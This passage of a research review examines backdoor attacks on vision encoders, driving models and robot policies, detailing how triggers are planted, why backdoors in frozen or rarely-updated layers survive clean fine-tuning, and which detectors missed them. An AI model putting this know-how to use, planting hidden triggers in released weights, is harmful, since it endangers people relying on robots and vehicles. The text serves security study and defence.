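Newer driving models leave less room for such checks because the network produces the path itself. A developer can still add a collision check after the network, but the check needs its own information about the scene. If it uses the same tampered backbone to find pedestrians, it may miss the same ones the driving model missed.

Shuai and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of video from the previous ones. A separate action module uses the world model's internal features to plan the car's path. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow, which made the backdoored world model predict an empty road.

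Shuai and colleagues then froze the world model and trained the action module only on clean driving paths. In test scenes where the car should have slowed or stopped for the rider, the action module planned to keep going 90.3% of the time, compared with 17.5% in a system built from a clean world model. The backdoor still affected the car's plans even though the action module was trained on clean data. This resembles the outcome in *BadNets*, since the poisoned weights were frozen. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive if the world model were fine-tuned too.

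Their test was also open-loop, meaning the system planned paths for recorded scenes and its plans did not affect what happened next. Open-loop scores are generally poor evidence of safe driving. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing a planner's view of the scene left its usual nuScenes scores almost unchanged. On clean scenes, Shuai and colleagues' tampered system had a slightly lower path error than the clean one, so a developer relying on that score would not have noticed the tampering.

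Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, tested backdoored policies by letting them drive a car in the MetaDrive simulator. The policies output steering and throttle directly, and the trigger was the movement of other cars. In one version, the car suddenly turned left when two others passed it at the same time. On the easiest roads, the policy completed every trip without the trigger and failed every trip with it. However, these policies contain no VLM and receive the positions of nearby objects from the simulator instead of camera images. Both defences compared in the main experiments act during the original training. One smooths the recorded movements of vehicles. On the easiest roads, it reduced failures caused by sudden braking to 21% but prevented none caused by the left turn.

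As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of how much of a backdoor in the backbone of a path-outputting driving policy remains after that backbone is fine-tuned on clean data. The closest evidence for driving is the near-zero result for LLaVA-1.5, which comes from a model that gives advice in text.

Work outside driving gives reason to doubt that the result would carry over. *When the World Lies* (2026) tests several repairs, including clean fine-tuning, on a backdoored world model that plans movements in a simulated reaching task. After the repairs that left the model usable, its success rate was 67% to 82% without the trigger and at most 10% with it. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a backdoor that redirects the path of a simulated robot arm worked 86.4% of the time before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000 steps. The arm's success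 on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2% after 5,000 steps, so part of the backdoor's decline probably came from the arm getting worse at moving objects in general.

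## A poisoned image encoder reused inside larger models

The backdoor in Ni and colleagues' driving model probably disappeared because clean fine-tuning changed the same weights that the attacker had changed. An attacker can avoid this by altering only the vision encoder, which many developers never train. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this approach with an attack called BadVision. They altered public encoders so that any picture carrying a faint pattern produces nearly the same features as a picture the attacker chose. Larger models that used these encoders then described the attacker's picture instead of the real one.

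### BadEncoder, the predecessor

Jia, Liu and Gong had already attacked simple image classifiers in a similar way in *BadEncoder* (2021). The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes this as the first demonstration that one compromised encoder can pass a backdoor on to the tasks built on it. Jia and colleagues altered an encoder so that any picture with the trigger, a white square in the corner, produced features close to those of a reference picture, such as a priority road sign. They then trained new classifiers on the encoder's features using clean data, without changing the encoder further.

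One of the encoders came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A German road sign classifier built on the poisoned version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.3%, meaning it put that share of pictures with the square in the attacker's class. The ASR was 5.4% for a classifier built on the clean encoder. Accuracy on ordinary signs was 82.1% with the poisoned encoder and 82.4% with the clean one. A single poisoned encoder could also carry three triggers for three different tasks, with ASRs between 93% and 100%.

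The attack depended on the new classifier recognising the reference picture. In a test with ten classes of photographs, one picture of a truck gave an ASR of 99.7%, but two others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier did not recognise them as trucks. When Jia and colleagues used all three together, the ASR was 99.2%.

### What BadVision does to the encoder

A VLM has to answer questions about a picture, so it needs more detail than a classifier, which only chooses a class. In LLaVA-1.5, the language model receives features for 576 patches of each image. Liu and Zhang's attack therefore had to imitate a whole picture, including its background and colours.

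In their scenario, the attacker takes a clean public encoder, alters it and publishes the result. The attacker doesn't know which language model a developer will attach or what the finished system will do. Let f be the original encoder, f′ the altered one, x any picture, Δ the faint pattern and t the attacker's target picture. The first aim is for a picture with the pattern to produce the target's features:

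cos(f′(x + Δ), f(t)) ≈ 1

The second is for a picture without the pattern to produce the same features as before:

cos(f′(x), f(x)) ≈ 1

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the CLIP encoder, the first similarity was about 0.85, compared with 0.29 in the clean encoder, and the second was about 0.95. The same pattern works on every picture and changes no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a person would hardly notice it.

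### Results in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

Liu and Zhang altered CLIP ViT-L-336px, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, and EVA ViT-G/14, the one in MiniGPT-4. They asked each VLM to caption pictures from five public collections, all carrying the pattern, and counted a success when the caption mentioned the main subject of the target, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The ASR was 100% for LLaVA-1.5 on all five collections and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. The captions did not reproduce every detail, and in MiniGPT-4's examples the cat was sometimes lying down and sometimes sitting.

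Because a faint pattern can also mislead an unaltered encoder, Liu and Zhang tested clean encoders too. An equally faint pattern succeeded on 10% to 53% of pictures for LLaVA-1.5, depending on the collection, and on at most 3% for MiniGPT-4, so most of the effect came from altering the encoder. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result in *BackdoorIDS*, measuring an ASR of 99% for BadVision on LLaVA-1.5.

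Liu and Zhang then ran eight standard benchmarks. The table gives five of the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Higher scores are better on every test. POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture.

| Benchmark | Clean encoder | Altered, no pattern | Altered, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 |
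| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| POPE, hardest version | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 |

The paper reports an average relative error of 77.6% with the pattern present, although a simple average of the eight losses in its results is about 86%. Even LLaVA-1.5's remaining score of 34.4 on GQA overstates its visual ability, because more than a third of the questions have only two possible answers. It got 54% of those right, little better than guessing, and 14.7% of the open questions. MiniGPT-4's average relative loss was smaller, about 45%, partly because it already answered poorly with a clean encoder.

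On images without the pattern, the altered encoder lowered LLaVA-1.5's three captioning scores by 3.9 to 4.7 points and its other scores by at most 0.6. A developer who also tested the original encoder might notice the drop in captioning. If the original publisher is honest, this comparison makes the attack easier to catch than a backdoor in a robot policy that has no clean version. DECREE, a detector designed for encoders, flagged neither of the BadVision encoders.

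In a driving example, Liu and Zhang showed LLaVA-1.5 a street scene with vehicles waiting at a red light and asked whether it could keep its speed. With the clean encoder, the model answered that it had to slow down. With the backdoor active, it described a tree-lined road and answered that it could continue. This test used one picture and a text answer, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how often it would occur.

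Another version of the attack has no target picture. It pushes the features of a triggered picture away from the correct ones, so the VLM can no longer identify what the picture shows. LLaVA-1.5's scores on five benchmarks fell from 62–91 to 0.3–2.4. This version may be more relevant to robots, because an attacker who only wants a robot to fail doesn't need to control what it sees.

### Why the larger models inherit the backdoor

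The developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 kept the vision encoder frozen throughout training. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) calls this the usual practice when adapting a VLM. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) still lists serving as a frozen component of a VLM among the main uses of such encoders.

The larger model inherits the backdoor in the same way as in Yao and colleagues' latent attack. Its later layers respond to a triggered picture roughly as they would to the target, however well they are trained on clean data. In the latent attack, the target was a class that the attacker expected the victim to use. BadVision requires no such guess because its target is a picture, and a general-purpose VLM can describe almost any picture.

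Liu and Zhang also moved the altered CLIP encoder from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-parameter version without further work on the backdoor. The attack success rate was 100% on 2,000 COCO pictures, and the backdoor never activated on clean ones. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes the two versions as having the same architecture but different language models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. The transfer shows that the backdoor doesn't depend on a particular language model, but it was an easy test because both versions were designed around the same encoder.

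However, a model built on a frozen poisoned encoder does not always inherit the backdoor. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, put various backdoors into a smaller version of CLIP, with "banana" as the target in most tests. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a banana". Liang and colleagues measured the ASR this way before and after fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data. Separately, they froze the poisoned encoder and trained a new classifier on its features. All figures in the table are the percentage of triggered pictures that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

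| Backdoor | Before further training | After clean fine-tuning of CLIP | Frozen encoder, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| BadEncoder | 89.0% | 53.2% | 1.4% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 87.4% |

BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ are the group's own attacks. The new classifier weakened every backdoor in the table more than fine-tuning did, even though the poisoned encoder had not changed. This may be because the new classifier learned from actual pictures of bananas, and a triggered picture can have features close to those of the word "banana" without being close to those of the pictures. Jia and colleagues' truck pictures also support this explanation. An attack works only if the later layers respond to the triggered features as the attacker intended, and BadVision probably does well at this because it copies the features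 of a real picture.

### Training the encoder itself

Some developers do train the encoder. In an appendix, Liu and Zhang report fine-tuning the altered CLIP encoder with three passes over 30,000 clean Flickr photographs. The average ASR fell from 100% to 94.2%, and the similarity between the features of triggered images and those of the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, a tenth as many clean images reduced the football backdoor's ASR to about zero.

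This is the best evidence that BadVision could survive when a developer fine-tunes the encoder, but Liu and Zhang don't say what task they trained the encoder on or how much its weights changed. Very light training would leave almost any backdoor in place. They also fine-tuned on everyday photographs similar to their test images. Training the encoder for robot arm control from camera images could change its features considerably more.

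How much of the backdoor survives also depends on the attack, as the clean fine-tuning results from Liang and colleagues show. Their fine-tuning also lowered a clean CLIP model's accuracy by about four percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### From a digital pattern to a real object

BadVision's trigger is a faint pattern added digitally across the whole image, so an attacker targeting a robot would need to alter the camera feed before it reached the model. Someone with that access could already do harm without a backdoor, for example by replacing the images, although an operator would find a faint pattern harder to notice.

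The pattern may also be fragile. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that ordinary image processing may destroy it. Huang and colleagues tested a method that adds noise to each image, then removes it with an image generator. This cut BadVision's attack success rate from 99% to 44%, but also lowered LLaVA-1.5's captioning score on clean images from 85.3 to 67.6. Resizing and compressing camera images might also weaken the pattern, though nobody has measured this on a robot.

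Printed triggers have worked on CLIP, but less often than digital ones. Liang and colleagues designed a small pattern resembling a QR code. Their attack succeeded 99.99% of the time when they added the pattern to images digitally and 65.0% of the time in their physical test, where printing errors, camera angle and partly hidden triggers could interfere. BadEncoder and BadCLIP both had a 0% success rate in the same physical test. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses something already visible in the picture as the trigger instead of an added pattern. Both studies attacked CLIP itself, with no robot policy attached.

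Attacks on robots have used physical triggers, but they planted the backdoor through poisoned robot data. The triggers in *FlowHijack* (2026) include an inverted cup and an open drawer, and the demonstrations include a real robot arm. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) also poisons robot data. One of its attacks combines a faint pattern over each camera frame with an altered starting pose of the arm.

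### The encoders in robot policies

Liu and Zhang didn't test a robot or vehicle, and the encoders they altered differ from the SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders in OpenVLA. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test in which they poisoned only SigLIP or DINOv2 and then built a VLA on it. The closest is *BadVLA*, in which the attacker alters the policy's perception module, freezes it and trains the remaining parts on clean robot data. But the attacker carries out both stages, so this doesn't test what happens when an independent developer adopts a poisoned encoder and trains a policy in their own way.

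The robot's behaviour would be hard to predict from the captions. If triggered camera images all produced the features of one fixed picture, the policy would receive nearly the same visual input however the arm moved. The robot might repeat one movement or stop, depending on the target picture and the policy's other sensors. Either would probably make the task fail, but an attacker would find it much harder to make the robot carry out a particular harmful sequence of actions.

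OpenVLA combines SigLIP and DINOv2 features for every image patch, so if an attacker altered only one encoder, the other would still encode the real scene. The policy would then receive conflicting features, which were absent from its clean training. It might rely on the accurate ones, or the conflict might disrupt its movements. Many robot developers also train the encoder along with the rest of the policy, and the Flickr test is too limited to show whether BadVision would survive this training.

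## A fine-tuned robot checkpoint adapted to new tasks

When a team starts from a robot checkpoint already fine-tuned for one task, a backdoor in it has to survive only the team's own, fairly short adaptation to a new task. Researchers have tested two kinds of backdoor by fine-tuning such checkpoints on clean data. The backdoor in *BadVLA* makes the robot fail, and two groups' measurements of how well it works after fine-tuning differ by about 60 percentage points. The backdoor in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* makes the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker, and it lost about 15% of its strength after fine-tuning.

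### How BadVLA works

*BadVLA* starts from versions of OpenVLA that are each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite. In the first stage of the attack, the attacker changes only the projector and keeps a copy of the original model for comparison. The training aims to keep the features of trigger-free images the same as in the copy, while making the features of each image with the trigger as different as possible from those of the same image without it. The cosine similarity between features with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 before this stage, when the trigger made almost no difference, to 0.21 afterwards.

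In the second stage, the attacker freezes the projector and trains the rest of the policy on clean demonstrations. The attacker doesn't give the robot a wrong movement to imitate at any stage. When the researchers skipped the second stage, the robot failed every trial, with or without the trigger. The second stage teaches the language model and action head to work well with the features of ordinary images. They never receive the trigger's features during training, so their response when it appears is more or less arbitrary. The Swedish sign network in *BadNets* failed for much the same reason.

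The average attack success rate (ASR) over the four suites was 98.3% when the trigger was a block of pixels, 97.8% for a red mug and 96.1% for a red stick. With the trigger in view, the robot completed no trials in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and suite, and 5% in the other two. The arm usually started normally, then drifted off its path as small errors added up, and missed its grasp.

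Other groups have confirmed that the attack works on a model that is not trained further, though not always as well. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 500 triggered trials per suite, and the robot failed all 2,000. They also put the backdoor into π0.5 on a real arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. With the block on the table, the arm completed 1 of 30 trials in each of two tasks. Without it, the arm completed 17 trials of the first task, picking up toy strawberries, and 28 of the second. A clean policy completed 26 and 30, so the backdoor had made the robot noticeably worse at the first task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the same attack made the robot fail 66.7% to 91.2% of triggered trials, depending on the policy.

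### Moving the checkpoint to another suite

BadVLA tested whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning by training each suite's backdoored checkpoint on each of the other three suites. Before this training, every checkpoint had failed all its trials on those other suites. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, with the success rate on ordinary trials in brackets.

| Suite where the backdoor was added | Moved to Long | Moved to Goal | Moved to Object | Moved to Spatial |
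|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 71.2% (70.0%) | 100% (98.3%) | 91.3% (86.7%) |
| Goal | 86.0% (81.7%) | – | 98.4% (96.7%) | 100% (100%) |
| Object | 98.2% (93.3%) | 94.9% (93.3%) | – | 100% (95.0%) |
| Spatial | 82.4% (78.3%) | 96.6% (95.0%) | 100% (100%) | – |

Nine of the twelve attack success rates are above 90%. The averages in *BadVLA* range from 90.6% to 97.9%, but each includes the original suite's score, which is carried over from before the fine-tuning. Without that score, the averages range from 87.5% to 97.7%, and the mean of all twelve results is about 93%.

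Even the lowest figure, 71.2%, is no sign that the backdoor had weakened. A clean model succeeded in 98.3% of ordinary LIBERO-Goal trials and this one in 70.0%, so the second bracket of the ASR formula is

70.0 ÷ 98.3 = 0.712

That equals the ASR, so the first bracket must be 1, which means that the robot completed no trials with the trigger in view. The same calculation gives zero or nearly zero completed trials for the other eleven results. The lower ASRs are lower only because the robot had not learned the new suite very well. Taken at face value, the test shows that clean fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor.

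The test was fairly small. The success rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 trials per suite, so the 70.0% could easily be six points too high or too low. The trigger appears to have been the pixel block, since the scores on the original suites match those for the block. The result might not hold for a real mug, because a mug's appearance changes with the viewing angle and the arm can hide it, whereas a block pasted into the image looks the same in every frame.

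### A much lower estimate

Zhou and colleagues tested BadVLA as a comparison for their own attack, which they designed to survive fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, they measured an average ASR for BadVLA of 31.7% on OpenVLA, 45.2% on π0.5 and 39.4% on SpatialVLA, another open policy. On a real robot arm, it was 36.6%. They calculated ASR with the same formula as *BadVLA*, so the scoring doesn't explain why the two papers' results differ.

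| Policy and suite | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 92.4% | 54.0% | 41.8% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 95.5% | 60.6% | 36.3% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.5% | 67.8% | 22.9% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 85.0% | 66.4% | 25.9% |
| π0.5, Spatial | 91.6% | 56.2% | 39.5% |
| π0.5, Object | 90.6% | 66.8% | 29.1% |
| π0.5, Goal | 89.8% | 20.4% | 72.5% |
| π0.5, Long | 82.0% | 50.8% | 39.7% |

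Zhou and colleagues write that BadVLA's effectiveness collapses after clean fine-tuning, which is a fair description of the LIBERO-Goal results for OpenVLA but not for π0.5. The trigger lowered OpenVLA's success on that suite by only 7.7 points, and most of the 22.9% there comes from the model getting worse at the suite overall. With π0.5, the trigger lowered success from 89.8% to 20.4%. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA failed 46% of trials with the trigger in view and under 8% without it. That backdoor was much weaker than before fine-tuning, but it would still be a serious problem for a team that owned the robot.

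### Why the two groups disagree

BadVLA's backdoor survived fine-tuning, and the explanation may depend on whether the fine-tuning changed the projector. If the BadVLA team kept the projector frozen, as in the second stage of the attack, the trigger would have distorted the features just as much after fine-tuning as before, so the backdoor's survival would be unsurprising. If they trained the projector along with the rest of the model, the result is much more impressive.

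The May 2025 version of *BadVLA* doesn't specify which weights were trained in this test. The instructions published with its code cover the two stages of the attack and the evaluation, but not the move to another suite. The abstract of the NeurIPS version repeats the claim that the attack is robust to fine-tuning, without giving details. Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA relies on the attacker being able to influence the user's fine-tuning. That would be a reasonable complaint if the user had to keep the projector frozen, but the main text of their paper doesn't specify which weights they trained in the comparison either.

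Training the projector may not fully explain why BadVLA lost most of its effectiveness in tests by Zhou and colleagues. They measured how much each part of OpenVLA-OFT changes during ordinary fine-tuning and found that the projector is one of the most stable parts, with weights that change 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head. By that measure, the projector should be a good place to hide a backdoor.

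The backdoor may have weakened because further training changed the later parts of the policy, most of all the action head. BadVLA doesn't link the trigger to a particular movement, so the robot's failure depends on how those parts respond to features they have never received, and their new response might be less harmful. But this explanation fits poorly with the BadVLA team's own test. The later parts must also have changed there, because the robot learned whole task suites from scratch, yet the trigger remained as harmful as before.

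The two groups also started from different models. Zhou and colleagues added their backdoors while training on 90 other LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned on the four suites. A policy trained on 90 tasks may handle strange features better than one trained on only ten. Zhou and colleagues also used a mug as the trigger rather than a block of pixels. Like anyone proposing a new method, they had more reason to make their own attack work well than a competing one.

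Fine-tuning the same backdoored checkpoint twice, once with the projector frozen and once with it trainable, could resolve much of this. Until then, a team that adapts a downloaded checkpoint shouldn't count on the lower figure, especially if it freezes the projector during its own training.

### Making a robot fail and choosing what it does

BadVLA is a disruptive backdoor, because it stops the robot from doing its task but doesn't control what the robot does instead. A targeted backdoor makes the robot do something the attacker has chosen. *AttackVLA* (2025) demonstrates both. A basketball in the scene makes the robot fail its task and move irrelevantly, while a purple ball together with a special word in the instruction makes it pick up a bomb. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate type, in which the trigger forces a single action such as opening the gripper.

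A robot can fail in any number of ways, and one bad movement is often enough. To complete a task of the attacker's choosing, it has to get every stage right. Suppose the task has five stages (approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement), and the robot gets through each one with probability p. Then

chance of completing the attacker's task = p⁵

If the robot has a 90% chance of getting through each of the five stages, it completes the task only 59% of the time. To reach 86%, it needs to get through each stage about 97% of the time. A backdoor meant only to disrupt the robot can be far less reliable at each stage. If the trigger gives each stage a 40% chance of going wrong, the robot fails 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time.

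*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tests two targeted attacks that would look nearly perfect if only failed tasks were counted, but that often did not make the robot complete the attacker's task. One of them, the earlier attack GoBA, made OpenVLA-OFT fail 94.2% of triggered trials on LIBERO-Goal, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. On LIBERO-Spatial, the robot nearly always reached for the right object, but completion rates fell at later stages. With GoBA, the rate fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. With a version of the targeted attack from *AttackVLA*, it fell by 45.0 points between release and stable placement.

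Targeted success is also easier to interpret than task failure. A clean OpenVLA fails 56.0% of LIBERO-Long trials when the trigger object is present because the tasks are hard, so a failure there is weak evidence of a backdoor. But a robot told to move a bowl doesn't pick up a cup and set it on a plate by accident, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* lists a 0% success rate on the attacker's task for the clean version of every policy on every suite.

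Disruptive backdoors can still be dangerous, but a targeted backdoor lets the attacker plan the consequences, and bystanders may not notice anything odd because the robot moves smoothly and competently.

### Redirecting the robot with 1% of the data

The main test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* uses a cup as the trigger. When the cup is in the scene, the robot picks it up and puts it on a plate, even though the user's instruction stays the same. Five of the 500 demonstrations in the training data, or 1%, show this behaviour. The researchers counted a success only if the cup rested on the plate for 12 consecutive steps without touching the table or the gripper.

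OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered trials on LIBERO-Spatial. The average across four policies and four suites was 78.2%, compared with 15.5% for the strongest earlier attack with the same share of poisoned data. The attack was weaker on a real arm, which completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed the user's task in 72. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy completed the user's task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a clean policy, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

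The full method requires an attacker who runs the training, because it handles clean and poisoned demonstrations differently and uses the policy itself to adjust how the trigger looks. The 1% figure therefore does not mean that anyone could carry out the attack by adding a few bad recordings to a public data set. The more realistic danger is a supplier who publishes the finished checkpoint. The attacker trains the backdoor with LoRA but merges the added matrices into the main weights before release, so whoever downloads the model has no separate file to delete.

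### Training the targeted backdoor on clean data

The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on clean data for 1,000 and 5,000 steps, and each time ran 500 trials with the trigger and 500 without it. The last column shows success on the attacker's task divided by success on ordinary tasks, which roughly separates the backdoor's decline from the robot's general decline.

| Clean fine-tuning | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's task | Ratio |
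|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 0.82 |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 0.81 |

The first 1,000 steps weakened the backdoor while barely affecting ordinary performance. After that, the two success rates fell by about the same amount, and their ratio hardly changed. The later drop from 77.4% to 73.4% is small enough to be chance. The additional 4,000 steps may therefore not have weakened the backdoor specifically, and there is no evidence in these figures that more training of the same kind would remove it. The ratio is only a rough guide, since a general loss of skill might affect the attacker's task more or less than the user's.

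The researchers attribute the backdoor's persistence partly to the merged weights, which serve both normal and malicious behaviour. They also point to the trigger, a whole object that remains recognisable when image quality drops slightly. But slightly blurring the camera images lowered success on the attacker's task to 72.6%, about the same drop as after 5,000 steps of training, and lowered success on ordinary tasks to 91.0%. The backdoor survived both the blurring and the training, but neither was a very severe test.

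Clean training normally improves a robot's performance, or at least doesn't harm it. Here it lowered ordinary success by five points, so the training recipe may not have been good, and a more careful team might get a different result. The test also covered only one policy and one suite, and it aimed to repair the robot on tasks it had already learned. Adapting a checkpoint to a new task would probably change the model more. The BadVLA team's test was more demanding in that respect, since the robot had to learn an unfamiliar suite.

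On the other hand, 73.4% probably understates how often the trigger would still ruin the user's task. Before the clean training, the robot failed the user's task in 96.2% of triggered trials, about ten percentage points more often than it completed the attacker's task. The researchers don't report how often the trigger made it fail the user's task after fine-tuning. If clean training mainly makes the robot clumsier at the attacker's task, it fails both tasks in some triggered trials, and the 73.4% doesn't include those.

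A team that didn't know about the trigger would see only the drop in ordinary success. It would then be sensible for them to stop fine-tuning early or go back to the downloaded checkpoint, where the backdoor is strongest.

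## A robot base model poisoned before release

A team that downloads a base model still has to fine-tune it on its own tasks, and a backdoor in the model has to survive that training. The most direct test so far of whether one can is by Zhou and colleagues, whose attack, INFUSE, puts the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. After clean fine-tuning on new tasks, the backdoored OpenVLA model completed 95.0% of simulated trials without the trigger and 3.1% with it.

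### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls the base model only until its release, and neither sees the user's demonstrations nor controls how the user trains. The attacker could be the model's publisher, or an employee or intruder with access to the weights before release.

Acting as the attacker, Zhou and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. In some of the demonstrations, a trigger object such as a blue mug was in the scene and the arm made a movement the attacker had chosen. Then, acting as the user, they fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations of other tasks. They describe the backdoor as effective after "arbitrary" fine-tuning by the user, but tests on a handful of data sets can't support a claim that broad.

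### Measuring which parts change

To find a lasting place for the backdoor, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the four main LIBERO suites and on recordings from a real robot. They then compared each part of the model before and after, using three measures:

- Mean absolute weight change is the average distance that a part's weights moved, or (1/N) × Σ |θ after − θ before|, where θ is a weight and N is the number of weights in the part.
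- Fisher-weighted change is the same average with each weight's change multiplied by √F, where F, the weight's Fisher information, is large if a small change in that weight would strongly affect the model's error.
- Activation shift is 1 − CKA, where CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similar a part's outputs are before and after training when it receives the same inputs.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) uses CKA to study how a VLM's internal features shift as it becomes a robot policy. Suppose each row of a matrix X holds a part's output for one input before training, and the matching row of Y holds its output afterwards. Then

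CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. CKA is 1 if the inputs that resembled each other before training still do so to the same degree, and it falls towards 0 as that pattern breaks up.

Zhou and colleagues combined the three measures, weighted equally, into one score for each part. The vision encoder, projector and language model were the stable parts. Their weights changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and of a small network that feeds the arm's own position into the policy. For the attack, they trained only the stable parts and froze the rest.

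That ratio compares average changes per weight, so it understates how much the backbone changes overall. OpenVLA's language model has about 7 billion weights. If an action head had 70 million weights and each changed 100 times as much, the total change would be the same in both parts.

The experiment also departs slightly from the attack scenario. Zhou and colleagues chose the stable parts by fine-tuning on the same LIBERO suites they later used to test the backdoor, whereas their attacker never sees the user's data. This probably matters little, because the attacker only has to know that the backbone changes less than the action head, and fine-tuning on other robot tasks would probably show this too.

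### Results after clean fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned OpenVLA and π0.5 on the four LIBERO suites. They fine-tuned SpatialVLA on Bridge, a collection of real robot recordings, and tested it on four tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. They also ran a poisoned OpenVLA-OFT on a real Franka Research 3 arm in three tabletop tasks. The success rates below are averages over those suites or tasks, and the attack success rate (ASR) uses the same formula as in *BadVLA*.

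| Policy | Clean model, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, with trigger | ASR, INFUSE | ASR, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT on the Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The paper's headline figure for simulation, 91.0%, is the mean of the three simulated results:

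(95.3 + 85.9 + 91.7) ÷ 3 = 91.0

The same calculation gives 38.8% for BadVLA, and neither average includes the real robot arm. INFUSE's 91.0% is an average of results ranging from 73.5%, for π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, to 99.9%, for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object.

BadVLA reports that its backdoor survived fine-tuning almost intact, so INFUSE's lead over it may be smaller than the table suggests. Simpler attacks did worse than either. For example, a version of BadNets, which pastes a fixed patch into the image, had an average ASR of only 7.8% on OpenVLA after clean fine-tuning.

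The attack had its lowest ASR on π0.5, partly because it made the policy worse in general. Over the four suites, the poisoned π0.5's success rate on ordinary trials was about six percentage points lower than the clean model's. A careful team might notice such a gap on a public benchmark, where it could look up the clean model's score.

Zhou and colleagues also compared which parts of the image the models attended to. After clean fine-tuning, the INFUSE model still attended strongly to the trigger object, while the models with other backdoors no longer did. Attention maps are only illustrative, but these maps are consistent with the success rates.

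### Where the backdoor has to be

The best evidence that the backdoor's location in the model matters comes from Zhou and colleagues. They put the backdoor into different parts of OpenVLA, fine-tuned each version on clean data, and averaged the results over the four LIBERO suites.

| Parts that the attacker trained | No trigger | With trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that change least | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
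| Whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Parts that change most | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

The 10.8% in the last row comes mostly from the policy getting worse at two of the suites. The trigger lowered success by only about two points, so the backdoor was effectively gone.

The whole-model result is more surprising, because that attacker also trained the stable parts. Training every weight probably spreads the backdoor across the backbone and the action head. The backbone may learn to signal the trigger in a way that only the altered action head turns into a bad movement. The user's training then changes the action head a great deal and breaks the connection. When the attacker freezes the action head, the backbone has to produce features that make an ordinary action head move the robot wrongly, and these features are more likely to keep working after the user's training.

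All the figures in the comparison come from after the clean fine-tuning, so they don't show how strong each backdoor was before it. An attacker who trains only the action head can't change how the policy processes the image, so the 10.8% could reflect a backdoor that was weak from the start rather than one that the user's training erased. This is less of a problem for the other two rows, since both attackers could train the parts that process the image.

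### Weight change and behaviour

A small change in weights doesn't necessarily mean a small change in behaviour. Consider one neuron in the backbone, with weights w and inputs x, whose response is w · x. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δw, the neuron's response to a picture of the trigger changes by

Δw · x(trigger)

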